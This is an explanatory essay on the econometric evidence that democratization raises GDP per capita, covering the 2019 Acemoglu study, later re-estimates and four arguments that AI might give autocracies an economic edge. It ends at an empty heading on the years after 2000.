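# "Democracy Does Cause Growth" and the claim that AI will make autocracies more efficient

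## The dispute over growth under autocracy, and the claim about AI

Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about whether democracy helps or hinders economic growth. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) concluded that it helps. Using data on 175 countries between 1960 and 2010, they estimated that a country that becomes a democracy is about 20 percent richer per person after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. People now cite this finding in a newer argument about whether artificial intelligence will give autocracies (here, all governments that are not democracies) an economic advantage.

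### What the two sides are measuring

GDP per capita is the value of what a country produces in a year, divided by its population. A political change might raise its level or its growth rate, and the difference between these effects grows over time. If a country permanently grows one percentage point a year faster, its GDP per capita will be about 28 percent higher after 25 years than it would otherwise have been, and more than 60 percent higher after 50, with the gap still widening. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated an effect on the level. To be 20 percent richer after 25 years, a country has to grow roughly 0.7 points a year faster during that period, but it can then return to its old growth rate. They concede in a footnote that they use the term "economic growth" for democracy's effect with "some abuse of terminology".

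Nobody can observe that 20 percent directly. *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025), a review from Stanford University's Democracy Action Lab, uses Chile to explain why. Chile grew quickly once it became a democracy, but nobody knows how it would have grown if the dictatorship had tightened its control instead. Economists call this alternative history the counterfactual, and they can only estimate it. The fact that most rich countries are democracies doesn't help much, because growth may also produce democracy.

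The source of growth also matters. Suppose that in one year a country's output grows by 5 percent, its capital stock (machines, buildings, roads) by 6 percent and its workforce by 3 percent. If capital has a weight of one third and labour two thirds, the extra inputs account for 4 percentage points of the growth in output. The remaining point is growth in total factor productivity, or TFP, which economists often interpret as better technology or organisation.

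A poor country can raise both its capital and its TFP by copying machines and factory methods that others have already developed, which is called catch-up growth. A country at the frontier already uses the best methods available, so it has to find new ones to keep raising its productivity. A government might be very good at copying and poor at inventing, so a long run of fast growth from a low base is not enough to predict how the same government will do once the country is rich.

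### The case for autocracy before 2019

The political scientist Knutsen recounts in *Playing the long game* that people who believed autocracies develop faster once pointed to Stalin's Soviet Union, later to Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea, and in recent years mostly to China. Their reasoning has changed less than their examples, and Democracy Action Lab traces it to scholars such as Samuel Huntington and Joan Nelson, who stressed how efficiently an authoritarian government could push through rapid industrialization while a democracy risked gridlock and policy made for the next election.

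The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman gave the popular version of the argument in 2009. He wrote that a single party led by a "reasonably enlightened group of people", as he thought China's was, can impose "politically difficult but critically important policies". The argument is right that some policies hurt voters now and bring benefits fifteen years later, and that a government that faces no election can wait for them. But it depends heavily on Friedman's condition that the leaders be enlightened. Autocracies vary far more in their growth than democracies do. Democracy Action Lab puts China at the top of the range and Venezuela at the bottom, so China's growth alone doesn't show how autocracies generally perform.

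Academic sceptics mostly made the weaker claim that neither democracy nor autocracy gives a country faster growth on average. "More political rights do not have an effect on growth," the economist Robert Barro wrote in his 1997 book *Getting It Right*. Adam Przeworski and three colleagues reached a similar position in 2000 using data for 1950 to 1990. They found that democracies and dictatorships with incomes below about $3,000 per person grew at much the same pace, and that both could grow well among richer countries, where dictatorships did so by holding down wages and steering the money into investment.

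Acemoglu and colleagues also cite a literature review by the political scientist John Gerring and three co-authors, who summed up democracy's net effect on growth over the previous five decades as "negative or null". The quotation is accurate, but it describes what earlier studies had found, and Gerring's group did not share that pessimistic view. In *Democracy and Economic Growth* (2005), they argue that researchers had wrongly focused on whether a country was democratic in one particular year. They propose treating democracy as a stock that a country builds up over time, so that its growth depends on how many years it has been democratic and how democratic it was in those years. They suggest that this stock affects growth through physical, human, social and political capital, and they report that the relationship holds across many specifications.

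Other researchers had found gains before 2019 by comparing countries with their own past. In *Democratisation and Growth*, Papaioannou and Siourounis (2008) followed countries that moved from autocracy to consolidated representative government. On average, annual growth per person rose by about one percentage point. Growth was slow during the transition and settled at a higher rate afterwards. This is a stronger claim than the 2019 result because it concerns the growth rate.

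Not everyone who used such methods got the same result. Romain Wacziarg co-wrote one paper that found a positive effect (with Dani Rodrik, in 2005) and another that found no significant effect (with Fabrice Murtin, in 2014). Guido Tabellini also published papers with each finding, a year apart. The research findings were mixed, though pessimism may have been the more common view among commentators.

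### Four versions of the claim about AI

The newer argument is often left unstated. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), disputes the common assumption that AI helps autocracies more than democracies because autocracies can use it without institutional oversight or public accountability. People who believe that AI will make autocracies economically stronger have different mechanisms in mind, at least four in all, and it is easy to shift between them without noticing.

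#### Planning

One mechanism concerns central planning and is a reply to an argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against economists who thought a planning board could run an economy if it had enough information. He objected that the information never exists in one place. A shipper makes a living by knowing which tramp steamers are travelling half-empty, and an estate agent by knowing about short-lived openings. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a planner, because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the decision has to stay with the "man on the spot".

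That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices supply it. If tin becomes scarce, its price goes up and tens of thousands of people use less of it. Few of them know, or need to know, whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Hayek was arguing against central planning rather than autocracy, and an autocrat can leave markets alone. But a ruler who wants to direct the economy from the capital faces the problem Hayek described.

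Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain and the AI operation at the Chinese company Baidu, suggested in 2018 that the problem was shrinking. In Axios' *Artificial intelligence is giving tyrants a brand new advantage*, he says that big data and fast computing "allow information to flow very quickly to the center". Central planning had crippled the Soviet economy and China's before 1979, but Ng thought it could now begin to challenge the free market. He said the pendulum was "swinging back a bit".

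A fuller statement came in September 2025. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, built a model of a headquarters and two local managers, who might run the cafés in a chain, and asked who should own the shops and ovens. Everyone puts in effort that no contract can spell out, and people try harder when they own something to fall back on. Two numbers drive the result. The first, λ, is the factor by which joint direction from headquarters multiplies the return on a manager's effort. The second, α, runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the return that a manager could still get working alone. Central ownership is sure to produce more whenever

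λ > 1 + 3α.

They represent Hayek's case by assuming that managers cannot hand over what they know. An oven is then useless to headquarters without the manager who knows the neighbourhood, so there are no gains from coordination and local ownership is better. They argue that AI changes this by turning unwritten local knowledge into data that headquarters can hold. Their example is Walmart, whose head office in Arkansas can learn from sales data what only a shopkeeper used to know.

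The model's other obstacle is attention. If headquarters oversees N units but can only process information about K of them, and the units are alike, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 units and an α of 0.1, if headquarters can follow only 50 units, the condition guarantees that central ownership is better only when coordination multiplies returns by more than 2.2. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, a factor just above 1.1 is enough.

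Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power, but that is not a forecast that autocracies will grow faster. Large private companies such as Walmart also exist in democracies. The 2019 study's lead author, Acemoglu (2023), wrote that even if Hayek was right about decentralization, AI "may have fundamentally changed the nature of the game".

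#### Resources

The legal scholar Angela Zhang made a different argument in 2024, about what a state can give its AI companies. *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage*, published in The Strategist, starts with the United Arab Emirates, where a state-funded institute had built Falcon, a language model that matched or beat some models from Meta and Alphabet. Cheap electricity and plenty of capital helped, but Zhang thinks the form of government did too, and that analysts overlook it.

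Part of the advantage is demand, since a regime that watches its population buys a lot of facial recognition, while the European Union has all but banned it in public spaces. Companies that win government contracts in China also get access to large stores of public and private data for training their systems, and firms in the Emirates have trained models on anonymised hospital records. Western companies would face legal hurdles at each of these steps. Zhang grants that authoritarian countries also have privacy and copyright laws, but says they enforce these laws laxly when they get in the way of the national goal. State-owned companies and sovereign wealth funds supply the money. Zhang concludes that a democracy cannot copy the Emirates' approach.

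More recently, Zhang has instead emphasized the advantages China might gain from deploying AI cheaply and on a very large scale (Zhang and Yang, 2026, *The Rise of the Chinese Platform State*).

#### Control

Nicholas Wright, a neuroscientist who works on technology, focuses on how surveillance affects the trade-off between repression and prosperity. In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order*, an article for *Foreign Affairs*, Wright (2018) writes that most political theorists had believed for decades that a government could either repress its people and stay poor or liberate them and get the economic benefits. In their view, some repressive countries grew for a while, but authoritarianism led to stagnation in the long run.

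Wright argues that AI lets a government monitor, understand and control its citizens much more closely, so it no longer has to choose between their obedience and their prosperity. In his view, this gives a large and economically advanced country a plausible way to make its people rich without freeing them. But he told Axios that AI does not clearly favour democracy or autocracy, and that the idea of control systems cheap enough to let autocracies compete was "still just a bet".

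By 2025 some writers thought that China had already shown an autocracy could be innovative, though AI was only part of their argument. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) credits Beijing with overcoming the "King's dilemma", the difficulty of keeping control while fostering innovation. In *How China achieved innovation without freedom*, the political scientist Lind (2025) sees China as an appealing model for other "smart authoritarians", including Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, and warns Western democracies not to assume that they will prevail.

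#### Erosion

The last mechanism, which requires no special talent from autocrats, is that automation could remove the need for the educated workers and mass armies that once gave rulers a reason to share power. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) makes this argument, developing an idea from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It quotes his 2018 statement that the success of democracies in the twentieth century "depended on unique technological conditions that may prove ephemeral".

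### What each version predicts

Zhang's argument, if it extends from AI companies to the whole economy, implies that autocracies will grow faster than democracies, because they can use an input that democracies choose not to use. The strong form of the planning argument implies the same, because it holds that a state that has as much information as the market also coordinates better. Ng's remarks don't go that far, and are consistent with planned economies only catching up.

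Wright argues only that autocracies will no longer have to choose between becoming rich and staying repressive, which could be true even if democracies become richer still. The erosion argument likewise implies only that democracies will lose their lead, although von Knebel borrows from the planning argument to suggest that centralized data could give autocrats an advantage. Zhang's argument and the strong form of the planning argument imply that the 20 percent gain from democratization estimated in 2019 will turn into a loss, whereas the control and erosion arguments imply only that it will shrink, perhaps to nothing.

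## How the 2019 study estimates a gain of 20 percent

China has grown much faster than France in recent decades, but it started with about a twentieth of France's income per person, so comparing the two is a poor way to judge their governments. Acemoglu uses this example in MIT News' *Study: Democracy fosters economic growth* (2019) to explain why the research concentrates on "switchers", the countries that changed from one form of government to the other. "Democracy Does Cause Growth" gets its estimate of 20 percent by comparing the switchers' GDP over time with that of similar countries that didn't switch, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which countries are similar.

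### Which countries count as democracies

Acemoglu and colleagues code each country as 1 in the years when it is a democracy and 0 in all other years. A country usually gets a 1 if Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, calls it "free" or "partially free" and it also has a positive score in Polity IV, an academic dataset that scores governments from −10 to 10. Freedom House's ratings only start in 1972 and Polity leaves out some small countries, so the study fills the gaps with other researchers' codings. It requires the sources to agree because a single index can jump from one year to the next when nothing has really changed.

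Some of the dates in the data come from historical research. South Africa, for example, counts as a democracy from 1994. According to the *Online Appendix for "Democracy Does Cause Growth"* (2019), Freedom House and Polity ratings alone would have made it a democracy in the early 1980s, under apartheid.

By this measure, 31.5 percent of countries were democracies in 1960 and 64.1 percent in 2010. There were 122 democratizations over this period and 71 reversals to nondemocracy. Argentina, for example, became a democracy in 1973, lost it in a coup in 1976 and regained it in 1983. Papaioannou and Siourounis had counted only the change in 1983, because it lasted. Acemoglu and colleagues object that nobody in 1973 could have known which democracies would last, and that using this knowledge in the measure could mix the effects of democracy with the effects of whatever helped it survive.

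GDP figures are available for 175 countries. About half of the countries with a democracy score never switch, with 45 remaining democracies and 45 remaining nondemocracies throughout. China is in the second group, so its growth enters the estimate only as part of the comparison group for countries that switch.

A 1 means that a country has competitive elections, some checks on the executive, a political system open to different groups and, to a lesser extent, civil rights. It doesn't mean honest or capable government. Acemoglu and colleagues warn in a footnote that democratization in this sense would not turn North Korea into South Korea. It would move North Korea closer to the average electoral democracy in their data. In 2010, the electoral democracies included Bangladesh, Indonesia, Kyrgyzstan and Nepal, all of which struggled with corruption and weak states.

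### The recession before democratization

Dictatorships often fall when the economy is doing badly. In the online appendix, the average chance that a nondemocracy democratizes in a given year is 1.84 percent. A 10 percent drop in GDP two years earlier adds about 1.3 percentage points to that chance, while permanently higher income has no clear effect on it.

This dip in GDP can mislead in either direction. Suppose a dictatorship's GDP per capita falls from 100 to 90, the regime collapses, and the economy takes six years to get back to 100, as it would have under any government. Someone who compares the average level of GDP before and after will think democracy made the country poorer, while someone who compares growth rates will credit democracy with the recovery. Acemoglu and colleagues think this may explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies, since those of growth rates tended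 to find gains and those of levels generally found no effect.

When "Democracy Does Cause Growth" compares levels of GDP per capita without allowing for past GDP, democracy appears to lower it by about 10 percent. That estimate is more than twice its standard error of 4.3, a measure of statistical uncertainty, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison depends on parallel trends, the assumption that the countries would have grown alike if none had changed regime. Countries that are already in recession when they democratize violate this assumption.

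### The main equation

The main solution is to allow for each country's GDP over the previous four years:

y(c,t) = β·D(c,t) + γ₁·y(c,t−1) + γ₂·y(c,t−2) + γ₃·y(c,t−3) + γ₄·y(c,t−4) + α(c) + δ(t) + ε(c,t)

y(c,t) is the logarithm of GDP per capita in country c in year t, and D is the democracy score, which is 0 or 1. β is the effect of democracy on GDP each year, and the four γs describe how past GDP affects present GDP. The country fixed effect, α, accounts for every difference between countries that doesn't change over time, such as their location or colonial history. The year effect, δ, accounts for whatever happens to all countries at once, such as a world recession. The error term, ε, contains everything else.

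β is the effect of democracy only if countries that change regime were not already heading for faster or slower growth than others with similar recent GDP and similar permanent characteristics. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "a strong assumption", though not an implausible one. It would fail if, for example, a growing middle class demanded democracy and also made the economy more productive in later years.

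They estimate the push at 0.787 and the four lag coefficients at 1.238, −0.207, −0.026 and −0.043. The push is in log points, or hundredths of a natural logarithm, which are close to percentages when they are small. In the year of democratization, GDP per capita is therefore about 0.79 log points higher than it would otherwise have been. A year later, the country gets the same push again and also keeps the earlier gain:

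0.787 + 1.238 × 0.787 = 1.76

In the third year, the second lag takes a little away:

0.787 + 1.238 × 1.761 − 0.207 × 0.787 = 2.80

The gap widens by about one log point a year for the first few years and then by less and less, because slightly under all of it survives from one year to the next. The lag coefficients add up to 0.963 before rounding, and this sum is the persistence of GDP. Once the gap has settled at some level L, the yearly push exactly replaces what fades, so L = 0.787 + 0.963 × L. Rearranging gives the long-run effect:

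L = 0.787 / (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21

The long-run estimate has a standard error of 7.2 log points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 35 log points. The estimated gain is 16.9 log points, or 18.4 percent, after 25 years and 23.7 percent in the long run, so "about 20 percent" is a fair round number for either.

The 25-year figure is safer than the long-run figure. Calculating the long-run effect involves dividing by a very small number, 1 − 0.963, so a small error in persistence changes the result a lot. When Acemoglu and colleagues fix persistence at 0.95 and re-estimate the rest of the equation, the long-run effect is 12.8, and at 0.98 it is 49.1. The 25-year effect changes much less, from 11.5 to 26.9. Estimating persistence together with country effects also introduces a small error, the Nickell bias, which shrinks as the number of years grows. Two methods designed to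 avoid this bias give long-run effects of 16.4 and 25.0.

The gain of 16.9 log points is the right figure for comparing two systems of government, because it compares a permanent democracy with a country that stays a nondemocracy for all 25 years. But a country that fails to democratize this year may do so later, and the online appendix estimates the chance that it would be a democracy by the end of the period at about 37 percent. Allowing for this reduces the gain after 25 years to 12.8 log points, which is closer to what a country gives up by missing a particular opportunity to democratize.

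Most of the extra controls that Acemoglu and colleagues try, such as trade, unrest and the age of the population, leave the long-run effect between 14 and 25 percent, although it falls to about 6 if each country has its own linear trend. The choice of data matters more than their description of the results suggests. With GDP figures from the Penn World Table, another standard source, the long-run effect is 11.6, which they describe as very similar to their main result. With Papaioannou and Siourounis's coding of democracy it is 21.5, but with Polity alone it is 4.4, with a standard error of 7.5. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to errors in the other codings. This is plausible, since random errors in classifying democracies would usually pull the estimate towards zero, but the result then relies partly on their judgement about which transitions were real.

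### Countries that nearly democratized

The equation assumes that GDP follows the same simple pattern everywhere and projects that pattern decades ahead. To avoid this, Acemoglu and colleagues also compare democratizing countries directly with nondemocracies whose GDP had followed a similar path over the previous four years.

One of the two methods "Democracy Does Cause Growth" uses is regression adjustment. It uses the countries that stayed nondemocratic to estimate how much GDP normally grows in the five, ten or twenty years after a given recent history. This estimate is used to predict how much each democratizing country would have grown without democratizing. The estimated effect of democracy is the difference between that prediction and the country's actual growth.

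For reweighting, "Democracy Does Cause Growth" estimates each nondemocracy's chance of democratizing, P, and weights those that stayed nondemocratic by P/(1 − P). A country with a 10 percent chance then counts eleven times as much as one with a 1 percent chance. Acemoglu (2014), in *Does democracy boost economic growth?*, describes this as comparing a democratization with an "almost democratization". A final version combines the two methods and gives the right answer if either underlying model is correct.

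| Years after democratization | Regression adjustment | Reweighting | Combined (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.8 (1.5) |
| 5–9 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 (3.1) |
| 10–14 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 7.0 (4.4) |
| 15–19 | 14.0 | 13.5 | 12.9 (4.9) |
| 20–24 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 23.7 (7.6) |
| 25–29 | 21.3 | 22.2 | 21.8 (9.6) |

*Average effect on GDP per capita, in log points, from Acemoglu and colleagues.*

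All three versions show a gain of about 24 log points after 20 to 24 years, but little clear effect in the first decade. The main equation implies a similar eventual gain, but more of it comes early, with about 8 log points in years five to nine compared with about 3 in these versions. A slow start is plausible in a country that has to recover from a recession and build new institutions. The jump of about ten points between the fourth and fifth rows is harder to explain, and part of it may come from a change in which countries are included. The data end in 2010, so only countries that democratized by 1990 can have a result for year 20. That leaves 44 of the 122 democratizations and excludes most of those that followed the collapse of the Soviet Union.

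These comparisons don't use country fixed effects. They assume instead that if two nondemocracies have had the same recent GDP, nothing else that affects their future growth makes one of them more likely to democratize. The two groups' GDP moves together before democratization, even in years not used for the matching, which gives this assumption some support. But this evidence can't rule out another cause of growth that arrives at the same time as democracy.

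Portugal shows both the appeal of the method and its limits. It became a democracy in 1976 and grew by 2.4 percent a year over the next three decades. The six countries whose GDP per capita had been closest to its own (Barbados, Gabon, Oman, Trinidad and Tobago, Uruguay and Venezuela) averaged 0.5 percent. But several of them depended on oil, and none could join the European Community, as Portugal did in 1986. Membership might count as a benefit of democracy, since a dictatorship could not have joined, but most new democracies can't expect it.

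### Waves of democratization

Something specific to a country, such as a growing middle class, could still cause both democracy and growth. Economists usually address this problem with an instrument, a variable that shifts democracy but affects GDP only through democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues use the fact that countries tend to change regime in regional waves. Much of Latin America lost democracy in the 1970s and regained it in the 1980s and early 1990s, and a wave of democratization in eastern Europe, central Asia and Africa followed the fall of the Soviet Union.

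"Democracy Does Cause Growth" divides the world into seven regions and splits each region according to whether a country was a democracy at the start of the data. A country's instrument is the share of democracies among the *other* members of its group. When that share rises by ten percentage points, the country's own chance of being a democracy rises by about eight points the following year. The paper then predicts each country's democracy score from this share over the previous four years and from the country's past GDP, and replaces the actual score with this prediction in the main equation. The prediction is meant to isolate the part of democratization that seems to have spread from a country's neighbours.

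The estimated yearly effect rises to 1.149 log points and the long-run effect to 31.5. But the long-run estimate has a standard error of 17.4, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 66.

This works only if a wave affects a country's economy solely by making the country more or less democratic. The end of the Soviet Union, for example, could violate this condition, because it changed trade, aid and economic policy across a whole region in the same few years in which it spread democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that democracy spreads within these groups much more strongly than changes in GDP do. They also control for the Soviet transitions, regional trends, and average GDP, trade and unrest among a country's peers. With these controls, the estimated long-run effect ranges from 25 to about 42 percent, which suggests that these factors aren't producing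 the result. Regional shocks that nobody measured could still contribute to it.

### How much the agreement adds

Acemoglu and colleagues say that the similar results give them confidence that the effect is causal, and the waves do add some evidence for this. The main equation still gives a long-run effect of 16.7 when it compares countries only with others in the same region that started under the same kind of regime. The estimate based on waves instead uses the variation that a whole group shares. A hidden cause that operated only within regions, or only across them, could not easily explain both results.

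But the strategies all use the same GDP data and the same list of democratizations, and they all rely on four years of past GDP to account for the recession before democratization. If a growing middle class brings both democracy and growth, the main equation and the matched comparisons will be wrong in the same direction. Using the waves avoids bias from causes confined to one country, but the resulting estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a gain of 20 percent from one of 5 or 50. The agreement between the strategies is good evidence that the result doesn't come from the form of the main equation, but much weaker evidence about the size of the effect.

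### Reversals, income and schooling

The main equation assumes that gaining and losing democracy have equal and opposite effects. When Acemoglu and colleagues estimate the two separately, a lasting reversal lowers GDP per capita by about 19 log points in the long run, with a standard error of 9.3, and democratization raises it by about 22. With the other two methods of estimating the equation, the effect of reversals is still negative but not distinguishable from zero. If any change of regime boosted growth, perhaps by removing a failing government, reversals should raise GDP too, and the estimates give no sign of this. *The Growth Effect of Democracy* (Persson and Tabellini, 2007), an earlier study that also matched similar countries, found that leaving democracy lowered annual growth by about two percentage points.

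Acemoglu and colleagues find no sign that democracy's effect on growth depends on a country's income, although a common objection is that poor countries aren't ready for democracy. The American judge Richard Posner, for example, wrote in 2010 that "dictatorship will often be optimal for very poor countries." For a country poorer than three quarters of the others, Acemoglu and colleagues use their main equation to estimate a long-run gain of 16 to 20 log points, depending on the year in which they measure income. This is close to their result for all countries.

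The gain seems to be larger where more people have secondary education, and falls to between 10 and 15 log points for a country in the bottom quarter. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that education makes democracy more stable by lowering the stakes in fights over who gets what, but they have no direct evidence for this. They find no similar pattern for primary or university education. They conclude that democracy doesn't harm growth even where schooling is low. Their main equation supports this, but when they use regional waves, three of their four estimates for countries with little schooling are negative, the lowest about −15. The standard errors are close to 20, so these results are also compatible with a sizeable gain.

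## What other researchers find when they re-estimate the effect

Most economists who have re-estimated the effect with the 2019 data still find that democracy raises GDP per capita, but their main long-run estimates range from about 4 to about 26 log points. Much of the disagreement is about how persistent GDP is, since a small change in persistence changes the estimated long-run effect a lot.

### Correcting the standard estimators

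*Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, 2019) reports the highest estimates. It keeps the main equation but corrects the usual estimators for Nickell bias, which makes GDP look less persistent than it is and so understates the long-run effect.

One of their corrections needs only simple arithmetic. The bias roughly doubles when the number of years halves. So if the full period gives the true value plus an error b, each half of the period gives the true value plus about 2b. Doubling the full estimate and subtracting the average of the two halves removes the error:

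2 × (true value + b) − (true value + 2b) = true value

Chen and colleagues use 147 countries with complete data from 1987 to 2009. With the standard fixed-effects method, the long-run effect is 16.1 before the correction and 25.7 after it. A formula that estimates the bias directly gives 25.9. With the Arellano–Bond method, one of the alternatives in the 2019 study, the effect rises from 21.0 to between 25.2 and 26.5. They describe these results as even stronger support for the original hypothesis.

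That is fair for their 23 years of data, but the correction matters much less over the full period. *Inference in Unbalanced Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (Czarnowske and Stammann, 2020) applies a similar correction to all 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and gets 22.2, barely above the original 21.2. The Nickell bias therefore gives little reason to think the original estimate was too low. The corrected estimates for the shorter period are also imprecise, with standard errors of 9 to 12.

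### Dropping countries and years

Eberhardt (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth: Comment*, tested how much the results depend on which observations are included. One exercise removes countries, starting with those that have the fewest years of data, and another removes the final years of the period one at a time. If the same equation described every country, neither should change the results much.

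The main estimate holds up well when countries with short records are removed. It stays close to 21 until only the 79 countries with complete data are left, when it is 15.6 with a standard error of 9.9. The other methods are more sensitive. Removing the 23 countries with the shortest records, which supply only 5 percent of the observations, lowers the Arellano–Bond estimate from 16.4 to 11.9 and the other bias-resistant estimate from 25 to 8. The estimate from regional waves falls from 31.5 to 2.7 once 18 percent of the observations are removed, but recovers to 12.8 when only countries with complete records remain.

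By trial and error, Eberhardt also found that leaving out three or four well-chosen countries made the results of these three methods statistically insignificant. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the Arellano–Bond and regional-wave estimates were only marginally significant to begin with, and Eberhardt points out that dropping a few more countries might make the results significant again. The changes in the size of the estimates are more worrying, because an average effect shouldn't shrink by two thirds when a twentieth of the data is removed.

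Acemoglu and colleagues had run their own outlier checks, removing or giving less weight to observations that the equation fits badly, and the effect survived. But those checks detect odd individual years. They could easily miss the problem Eberhardt suspects, which is a group of countries whose GDP follows a regular pattern that differs from other countries'. In the regional-wave estimates, GDP is generally less persistent in the countries and years that Eberhardt dropped than in those that remain. Using one persistence figure for all of them may inflate the long-run effect.

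Eberhardt estimates a separate effect for each of up to 86 countries that changed regime and averages them, giving extreme results less weight. Worldwide shocks could distort these estimates, since a financial crisis hurts some countries more than others. To allow for this, Eberhardt controls for the average GDP, investment and trade of 42 countries that were never democracies, and lets the effect of these averages differ for each country that changed regime.

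The average long-run effect is then 6 to 8 percent, or around 10 percent if the equation also includes each country's own investment and trade. Unlike most of the original estimates, it changes little when countries with short records are excluded. It also depends less on how democracy is coded. With a different yes-or-no measure, by Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland, the original methods mostly give statistically insignificant long-run effects, while Eberhardt's gives 8 to 12 percent.

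### Whether countries share a common trend

The lowest estimates come from two econometricians who question the parallel trends assumption. Since the year effect in the main equation is the same for every country, it can't explain why some countries grow faster than others. Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, argue that countries differ in how much they benefit from advances in world technology, for historical, political or institutional reasons. They replace the common year effect, δ(t), with a term of the form

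γ(c) × f(t)

where f(t) is the state of world technology and γ(c) is country c's own response to it. (This γ is unrelated to the lag coefficients in the main equation.) Nobody can observe f(t) directly, so they use the yearly averages of GDP and democracy across all countries as a substitute.

Suppose a country grows faster than average every year because it is good at absorbing foreign technology. An equation that gives all countries the same trend can't account for this, so it fits the data by treating each year's gain as almost permanent. Estimated persistence is then too close to 1, which makes the estimated long-run effect of democracy too large. Pesaran and Smith prove that if technology keeps advancing and countries respond differently, estimated persistence tends towards 1 in large samples, whatever its true value.

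They test this on the original data. They need at least 24 years of observations per country, which leaves 148 of the 175 countries, but the smaller sample makes almost no difference by itself: the old method gives 21.5. When they let countries respond differently to world technology, the yearly push does not shrink. It rises from 0.787 to 0.947, although its standard error also rises, from 0.226 to 0.574. But 1 minus persistence, the number that the push is divided by, goes from 0.037 to 0.164:

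0.787 / 0.037 ≈ 21

0.947 / 0.164 ≈ 5.8

The difference takes some years to appear. Running both sets of coefficients forward gives a gain of 4.9 log points four years after democratization with the original estimates and 4.1 with the new ones. After ten years, the gains are 10.2 and 5.6. By then the new gain has almost stopped growing, while the original one keeps growing for decades.

The long-run effect of 5.8 has a standard error of 3.6. If persistence can also differ between countries, the estimate is 5.9 (standard error 3.1). If the effect of democracy can differ too, only the 73 countries that changed regime are informative, and their average effect is 4.3 (standard error 3.0). All three estimates are clearly below 21, but none is distinguishable from zero at the usual 5 percent level, although the second comes close.

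Acemoglu and colleagues had already estimated 6.1 with linear country trends (footnote 13). Pesaran and Smith use a more flexible version of the same idea and get nearly the same estimate.

#### The case for each model

Acemoglu and colleagues defend their main equation by arguing that factors such as commodity prices, farm productivity and technology affect a country's future GDP mainly through its current GDP, so countries with similar recent GDP should have similar prospects.

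Giving every country its own trend can also hide part of democracy's effect. If a country democratizes in 1985 and gets steadily richer because of it until 2010, a trend fitted to the whole period from 1960 will slope upwards partly because of those gains, and the estimated effect of democracy will include only what is left. If democracy works slowly, for example through schooling and health, a model with separate trends could miss much of the effect. Pesaran and Smith similarly acknowledge that their method, which removes any influence that stays constant or changes slowly, "seemingly throws the baby out with the bathwater". When they study some of these influences separately, they find that countries with better protection against expropriation have higher GDP. A country's form of government might affect growth in the same way.

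Their estimate may also be too small because of Nickell bias. They expect the bias to matter little because their data cover more than 50 years per country on average, but that figure is for their other datasets. The democracy data average 40 years per country.

On the other hand, some countries clearly had their own growth rates for reasons that came before democracy. South Korea grew very fast for decades before it democratized in the late 1980s. In an equation with a common trend, the continuation of that growth can show up as an effect of democracy, unless four years of past GDP are enough to predict it. Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether the persistence of GDP was equal to 1 and comfortably rejected this. But they note that the test requires every country to have the same persistence and the year effects to capture all the shocks that countries share. Pesaran and Smith reject both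 conditions.

The choice therefore depends on why growth differed between countries for so long. If recent GDP captures the reasons, the common trend is justified and the flexible model removes real effects of democracy. If the differences come from something lasting, such as an export industry or a capable civil service, the flexible model is safer. The matched comparisons in the 2019 study offer some support for a slow effect, since they don't use persistence and still show gains growing after 20 years. But they rely on the same assumption about recent GDP, so they can't settle the question. An effect of 4 to 6 log points probably measures what democracy adds within about a decade, while the country trends absorb at least part of any slower benefits.

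#### A smaller departure from the common trend

Czarnowske and Stammann relax the same assumption less drastically. They keep the country and year effects and add a "factor", an unobserved worldwide shock that can affect each country to a different degree. They estimate from the data when the shock occurred and how much each country responded. In the latest version of their paper, from May 2026, the long-run effect is 12.3 with one factor (standard error 5.8), 17.0 with two and 18.5 with three.

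They prefer one factor and say that the effects are "roughly halved". This compares 12.3 with the highest of the original estimates, 25.0, but the reduction from the main estimate of 21.2 is about two fifths. Of their six statistical tests for the number of factors, three select one and three select none. Using none would bring back something close to the original equation. They choose one because including too few factors does more harm than including too many, but that is also a reason to take the higher estimates with two or three factors seriously.

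In their preferred version, persistence hardly changes, at 0.958, and the yearly push falls to 0.519, which is the opposite of what Pesaran and Smith find. Both pairs of researchers conclude that countries' different responses to world shocks inflated the original estimate, but they disagree about whether the error was in persistence or the yearly push. This may be partly because Pesaran and Smith let each country respond separately to six yearly averages, including past values of world GDP, which leaves much less of the country's growth for democracy to explain.

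### Misreported GDP

All the estimates so far rely on GDP figures that governments helped to produce, and dictators have a motive and an opportunity to exaggerate them. In 2022, the economist Luis Martínez compared official growth with satellite measurements of countries' brightness at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martínez estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35 percent.

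If the nondemocracies in the comparison group exaggerate their growth, the measured gain from democratization is too small. The error could be large. A dictatorship that really grows by 3 percent a year and exaggerates by 35 percent reports about 4 percent, and that extra point is larger than the estimated yearly effect of democratization, 0.787 points. The 35 percent figure is an upper estimate, but even half that exaggeration would cause a sizable error.

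### The years after 2000

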